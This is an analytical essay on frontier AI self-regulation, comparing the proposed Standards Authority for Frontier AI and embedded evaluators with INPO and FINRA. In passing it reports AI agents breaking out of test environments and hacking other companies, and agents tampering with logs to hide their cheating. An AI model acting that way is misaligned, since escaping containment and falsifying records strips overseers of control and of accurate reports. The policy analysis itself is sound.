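On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rather than create a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The body would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis wrote that most of its funding should probably come from industry, because the body would need world-class engineers and a lot of computing power.

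FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American brokers, checks whether they comply, and can fine or expel them. This is supervised self-regulation, because the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong. A body modeled on FINRA would therefore need the backing of a law or a government agency.

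The White House considered such an arrangement and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information, blames opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's chips. The two explanations are compatible. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reported that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

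The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission had told the nuclear industry to set its own standards, but it also wanted a stricter regulator.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before September 12, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Amodei also called for slower development of AI, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

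The timing suggests that the summer's intrusions by AI agents added urgency to the plan but did not start it. Hassabis made his proposal in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the first of the intrusions, and the companies had known about one another's safety concerns for years. Huang called the more extreme warnings about AI irresponsible and unscientific.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

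On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The plan gave it four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The last task addresses a weakness of the 2023 promises to the White House, which nobody monitored. For instance, a promise to protect model weights could become a list of security measures for an auditor to check.

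The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's center for AI standards, the former AI safety institute, already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted to add to the government's tests but had not settled how to divide the work. The choice matters because a body that only accredits auditors depends on what those auditors choose to examine, and outside audits did little for Responsible Care.

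Stan noted that nobody had set out the Standards Authority's enforcement powers. Without them, or an agency to approve its rules, it would resemble FINRA in its funding and some of its tasks but would lack the features that make brokers obey FINRA. The companies could still give it some power by contract, for example by agreeing to delay the release of any model that failed a test, or to let it publish the name of any member that refused an audit.

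The group was also discussing who should lead it. According to 李, the people discussed for chief executive, chair and other senior positions included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Most of these people are better known for policy or investment than for inspection, whereas INPO's first president came from a Navy that had been inspecting reactors for decades.

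The possible science advisers have more relevant experience but closer ties to the companies. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Commerce Department's center. METR evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Barnes advised a body that set qualifications for evaluators, she would help write the standards for her own organization's work. The pool of experts is small, so some such conflicts may be unavoidable. Some of the people on the list had not yet heard from the companies.

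### Members and critics

The Standards Authority's membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They might come under the Authority's standards later if their models passed a capability threshold, which the Authority itself would set.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to the dominant companies writing them. Others in the industry worried that the Standards Authority would make it harder for competitors, especially those with open models, to enter the market.

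This objection has some merit, because three companies would set the threshold that determined which of their rivals needed testing. But the founders would bear most of the early costs, because their models would be evaluated first. The danger to competitors would come later, if a small company's model crossed the threshold and the company had to pay for an audit designed for Google. The founders could reduce this danger by giving smaller developers a say in the standards and by basing fees on company size, as INPO does.

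Other critics doubt that the companies should police themselves at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record partly supports this view. After three years it had useful publications and a channel for sharing information about threats, but it was not doing the testing and auditing that its founders now wanted from another body.

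Companies have continued to make promises outside both bodies. SiliconANGLE reported the creation of another group in July (*Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

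### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have gone further on their own by giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

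OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception, among other things, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to study what happens inside a model. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few months could matter a good deal, because OpenAI may have replaced the model by then.

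METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, so the comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, which makes them more like the NRC's resident inspectors. METR's position is closer to that of the General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom, who were also there by invitation and could turn to the NRC when the company did not act.

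An embedded evaluator has some advantages over an INPO team. It can stay for months, so staff cannot put on a good performance as easily as they could for a two-week visit. It does not work for a competitor, so a company can more easily show it trade secrets. INPO's evaluations stay private, but an embedded evaluator can publish its findings, so customers and lawmakers can learn about a problem that the company has not fixed.

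But these arrangements do not cover the whole industry or apply a common standard. METR works with both companies and might be able to compare them if it can examine similar things at each. Companies that admit evaluators do not penalize a company that admits none.

Governments could make such access compulsory, so that monitors would not depend on a company's continued goodwill. On November 18 California released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories and emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

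### INPO's functions compared

The largest gaps are in training and insurance. INPO accredits the programs that train reactor operators, whereas the Standards Authority would set qualifications for the people who audit AI companies, not for those who build or run the models. Neither the Forum nor the reported plan for the Standards Authority involves an insurer that could charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it.

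| Function | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (as reported in September 2026) | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Has: team visits and continuous monitoring | Lacks | Plans to support outside testing; undecided on doing its own | Have: broad access at Anthropic, agreed scopes at OpenAI |
| Ratings | Has: private grades for every plant | Lacks for companies; has a scale for jailbreaks | None reported | Lack a common grade |
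| Event reports | Has: compulsory for members, with follow-up | Has voluntary sharing among members | Plans rules for reporting incidents | Can publish findings, subject to redaction |
| Training | Has: accredits plants' programs | Lacks; publishes guidance | Plans qualifications for auditors only | Lack |
| Insurance | Has: insurer requires membership or equally good oversight | Lacks | None reported | Lack |
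| Sanctions | Has: pressure from chief executives, suspension, possible loss of insurance | None for ignoring its guidance | Powers not set out | Lack, apart from the effect of publication |

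## Whether INPO is a fair model for AI

AI companies could copy INPO's methods more easily than they could recreate the pressures that made utilities accept them. Inspectors could visit an AI laboratory, and developers could share reports of failures, much as utilities do. But a developer may gain customers from a rival's accident, no American agency licenses its models, and it doesn't depend on an insurer that could drop it. These differences matter most for companies that are reluctant to cooperate.

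### The case for the model

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety programs, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that groups of companies were key to making both industries safer, and that such groups can use their members' expertise and money to address new risks without overburdening them. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they do not treat voluntary programs as a substitute for government.

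In an opinion article from October 24, 2026, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies Rees's phrase to AI companies, calling them "hostages of one another". Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but thinks the more immediate question is whether the companies can act on their own before they lose their credibility in an accident. Bhardwaj offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint.

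Bhardwaj's AI companies are hostages in a somewhat different way from Rees's utilities. The utilities feared that one company's accident would hurt them all. Bhardwaj worries that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. A utility had no such reason to follow a careless neighbor, because the neighbor could not take its customers. Competing companies may well want common rules, but each can also gain by breaking them.

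Trout makes the fullest case that AI developers share the consequences of one another's failures. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, so competitors would bear much of the harm caused by one careless company. Trout concludes that developers need to police one another or share information, and thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be a start, though it has "a very long way to go". Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

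*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, found that researchers writing about domestic safety rules were also generally optimistic about adapting proven methods to AI. But their optimism covers nuclear regulation as a whole, including liability law and the duty to show that a plant is safe, so it is weaker support for copying INPO alone.

### When a rival's accident brings in customers

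In the earlier example of shared fate, an accident at one utility hurt all the others. But AI developers sell competing products, so some customers who leave one developer after an accident will go to another.

Suppose there are six developers. An accident would cost the developer responsible $5 billion and each of the other five $3 billion through new rules, delays and lost trust. As before, a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of an accident at one company by 0.001. It is worth $5 million to the developer that would take it, which is less than it costs, and $3 million to each rival. The industry gains $20 million in total, twice the cost. So far, the developers are in the same position as the utilities.

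If customers leave the developer responsible and each of its five rivals gains G from them, that developer loses another 5 × G. A rival that would otherwise lose L, here $3 billion, then values the precaution at 0.001 × (L − G).

| Gain to each rival from new customers | Value of the precaution to the developer taking it | Value to each rival | Value to one developer of policing all five rivals |
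|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $15 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| $3 billion | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| $4 billion | $25 million | −$1 million | −$5 million |

A developer loses its incentive to police others when G reaches L, at $3 billion. Above that, it does better if a rival has an accident. Developers would stop paying for a joint body at a lower G: if membership cost each of them $8 million, it would not be worthwhile once G passed $1.4 billion.

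The precaution is worth $20 million to the industry whatever the size of G, however, because customers who switch only move money from one company to another. A larger G gives rivals less reason to police a developer and gives the developer more reason to police itself. Once G reaches $1 billion, the developer's own benefit covers the cost of the precaution. Competition can therefore replace some of the policing that INPO does.

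It can do this only if customers notice the danger and the company can bear the loss. Trout argues that competition already rewards developers for fixing frequent failures, such as made-up facts, because customers see them. It does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, which may mostly hurt people who aren't customers. A developer with only $8 billion to lose would also value the precaution at no more than $8 million and skip it, however many customers it risked losing.

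Some evidence suggests that competition is weakening safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, citing competitors who were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI shortened its testing before release. RAND, a research institute, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical plants, and also thinks competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. INPO survived the deregulation of electricity, but its members were not competing over reactor designs.

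Nobody has measured L or G for AI. Governments can raise L by responding to one company's accident with restrictions on every company, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island and Australia now plans to do. Punishing only the company at fault is fairer, but it gives the others less reason to watch their rivals.

### The regulator behind the body

INPO could always report its findings to the NRC, which could close a plant. An AI body could turn to several governments, but none would have quite that power.

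California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident and protects whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

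These laws would give a private body a starting point, since they require developers to disclose problems they might otherwise hide. But they do not create a license that a state could revoke. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. Peach Bottom's owners put up with small fines for years and changed course only after the NRC shut the plant.

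The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Of all the powers in these laws, the power to restrict a model is the closest to the NRC's shutdown order.

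Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not cover the tests in which agents broke out and hacked other companies.

The American government has also forced a developer to withdraw a model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made the company disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes the two interventions to fears about cyberattacks and reports that officials privately considered a hands-off policy untenable.

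This shows that Washington can stop a model when it wants to, but it doesn't give developers a clear reason to police one another, because they can't tell what conduct would bring on the next intervention or what would end it. Utilities could at least read the NRC's written rules. A private body would also need the government's help with some tests. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence.

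### What inspectors could measure

INPO could grade plants because people who ran reactors broadly agreed on how to run one well. It could also compare plants using standard measures, such as the number of automatic shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. AI developers have no comparable measures of safe operation. Tests can show that a model knows how to attack a computer network, but not how likely it is to cause a serious accident. An AI system, unlike a reactor, may also tamper with the records used to monitor it. OpenAI's agents, for example, interfered with logs to hide their cheating.

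However, INPO started without a good theory of accidents. It looked at the best practice it could find and at how managers dealt with problems, and evaluators could do the same at AI companies. OpenAI, for example, took up to fifty-four days to find the Medicare breach and at least another twenty-nine to report it. An evaluator could ask every developer for these two figures for each incident and compare them.

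Like the nuclear industry's figures, these would be lagging indicators, showing how a company handled its last failure. A company that never looked for intrusions would have none to count, so evaluators would need to check how thoroughly each company searched its logs before comparing the delays.

The speed at which AI changes is a more serious problem. Thomas notes that rules for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. A report on how a valve fails stays useful because a utility may use the same type for decades, whereas a report about one model's weakness may be out of date within months. Rex Tillerson made a similar objection when the spill commission considered an INPO for oil.

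Many lessons from an incident would still apply after the model involved was replaced. If an agent escapes because a test computer had an open internet connection, the next model may run on the same computer. But INPO's old schedule of visits every two years would not work for AI, because evaluators would miss several generations of models. They would need to stay at the company or receive data continuously, as INPO now does.

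### Few members, most of them rivals

Thomas estimates that an AI body might have about a dozen members. INPO had more than that in 2010, and the chemical industry had far more companies. The chief executives of the AI companies could all meet in one room, and none could escape the others' notice.

Having a small number of developers also helps with the "unilateralist's curse", a problem Trout takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. Even if every developer means well, the one that most underestimates a danger may go ahead when the others would not. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41 percent with five developers (1 − 0.9⁵) and about 72 percent with twelve. If they shared their test results before release, the others could warn the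 one that was wrong.

But having few members makes it harder to find inspectors. INPO borrows experienced people from other utilities, most of whom have nothing to gain commercially from what they see. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth a great deal to Google. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they may know less about how a leading company builds its models. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to a shared insurer, and Thomas would let them help draft rules while permanent staff did the inspections. Thomas's arrangement protects trade secrets better.

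The members would also differ from one another more than utilities did. Developers of open models cannot withdraw a model after its release or control how people use it. Chinese developers compete with American ones but are unlikely to let an American body inspect them. Thomas would make American companies responsible for the safety of the foreign models they deploy. He expects this to work better for businesses than for individual users.

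### An insurer with something to lose

NEIL covers a utility's own losses, but an AI accident might leave the developer's computers intact, and most of the damage would fall on other people. The developer would then need insurance only if it expected to have to compensate them. The threat of losing coverage would therefore worry an AI developer less than it worries a utility, unless the law required the developer to be insured.

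Trout proposes such a law. It would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion in insurance against named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They could not use a subsidiary that insured only its parent, because the risk would stay inside the company. If developers did not form their own mutual insurer, the government would make insurance companies provide the coverage jointly.

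Ordinary insurers probably would not offer that much. After talking to some, Trout expects that a few might insure a developer for a few hundred million dollars and charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

Thomas is skeptical of relying on insurance because private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million and insurers of computer systems took decades to make their customers more careful. He also describes the layer above the nuclear policies as government insurance, but reactor owners now provide it through retrospective premiums. The nuclear precedent therefore supports Trout's proposal somewhat better than Thomas allows.

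Pricing is harder to solve because an insurer would have hardly any past losses to study, so it could not say that one developer was twice as dangerous as another. Trout replies that the insurer could still charge more for wider use of a model and refuse to cover a company that lacked basic protections. These measures would be useful, but they would reward a developer for meeting a minimum, whereas NEIL gives its best rates to plants that INPO considers excellent. Six developers would also be a small pool. If they shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay about $333 million, which Google could afford far more easily than a start-up could.

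One detail of the nuclear history supports requiring insurance before an accident. Trout points out that the retrospective premiums of 1975 did not lead reactor owners to create a mutual or an effective body to police themselves. They created these only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. This was a small worry for nuclear utilities in 1979 because they were local monopolies, but AI companies already face a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

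The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

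Much of the antitrust dispute is about a joint slowdown by AI developers. INPO never needed a similar agreement, since it doesn't tell utilities how much electricity to produce. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is one example. Visits by independent evaluators should be no harder to defend, as long as companies don't use them to learn one another's prices or release dates.

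Penalties are riskier. If five developers agreed to shut a sixth out of an insurance pool or delay its next model, the sixth could argue, sometimes correctly, that they were using safety to get rid of a competitor. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is enough or agencies should issue clearer guidance. Guidance would probably be enough for visits and shared reports, but a government agency should review the decisions of any body that could hold back a rival's product.

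### FINRA's pattern

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has that kind of supervision. Thomas considers it a better model than INPO, whose nuclear self-regulation he calls "unsupervised". The word is accurate for INPO's plant evaluations but slightly too strong overall, because the NRC reviews INPO's accreditation of training every year.

| | INPO | FINRA | Thomas's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
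| Membership | Voluntary, but every reactor owner belongs | Compulsory for more than 3,000 brokerage firms | Compulsory above a set amount of computing used in training |
| Approval of rules | By INPO itself, except in training | By the Securities and Exchange Commission | By a federal supervisor, which could write its own rule if the body failed to act |
| Board | Executives of member utilities | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority of two or three |
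| Penalties | Peer pressure, suspension, possible loss of insurance | Fines, suspension, permanent bars | Extra tests and monitoring; large fines and suspension of models by the supervisor |
| Money | Dues | Industry fees; a budget of $1.3 billion | A levy on companies that provide computing power |

Compulsory membership solves the problem in the reworked example. A developer that stands to profit from a rival's accident has no reason to support a voluntary body, but it would have to obey a compulsory one. Developers could also spend money on safety knowing that their rivals had to do the same. FINRA can also act fairly quickly, because its minor rule changes take effect at once, though the Securities and Exchange Commission has sixty days to reverse them.

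FINRA's history is only partly reassuring. In 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. After the scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission required more public members on the governing board. Bernard Madoff's fraud later went undetected for years. Thomas argues that hiding would be harder among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of brokers. This is probably true of a whole company, but one agent's intrusion can still go unnoticed among billions of runs.

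FINRA's legal powers would also make inspections less candid. A broker who admits a mistake to FINRA may be supplying evidence for a fine, whereas a plant's staff can discuss a weakness with INPO's evaluators more freely. Because a company can appeal a penalty in court, FINRA's rules have to be definite enough to enforce, while INPO can ask for excellence and raise a suspicion it cannot yet prove. A good AI body might separate confidential visits from enforcement and report only serious dangers to the government, as INPO does.

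The FINRA model needs a government supervisor, and one is hard to find in Washington now. Thomas would build one around the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, but that center still had no permanent leader in November 2026. He also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the private body's board for independence. These problems are partly an argument for INPO's arrangement, in which inspectors do not depend on whoever holds office.

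Without a law, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be closer to INPO without the NRC than to FINRA.

### What developers could copy now

Event reporting would be the easiest part of INPO to copy. The Frontier Model Forum already has a way for members to send reports, but they choose what to report. They could instead agree to report every case in which an agent leaves its test environment. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events are reportable, which would make it harder to dismiss an embarrassing event as minor afterwards. Each company could also name someone who must answer every report in writing.

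Developers could also adopt common inspections without waiting for a law. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If it asked both companies the same questions, and other developers let it in on the same terms, the chief executives could compare the answers in private once a year. These meetings would put less pressure on them than INPO's do, because one company's bad result might help its rivals. They would still prevent a chief executive from claiming not to know about a weakness.

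The Standards Authority's plan to qualify auditors could become useful if Illinois accepted those qualifications for the annual audits due in 2028, much as the NRC relies on INPO's accreditation of training. Illinois would need to review the Authority's work regularly, because outside auditors made little difference to Responsible Care.

Grades can't affect a company's premiums until there is an insurer and better measures of safe operation. Expelling a member will mean little until membership provides something developers need. A company that expects to do badly can stay out of a voluntary body, and the first companies to join may be the ones that least need inspecting. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the agreement from antitrust claims, and have federal agencies buy only from developers that met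 its standards. This would not require a new law, and it would give developers that sell to the government a reason to join.
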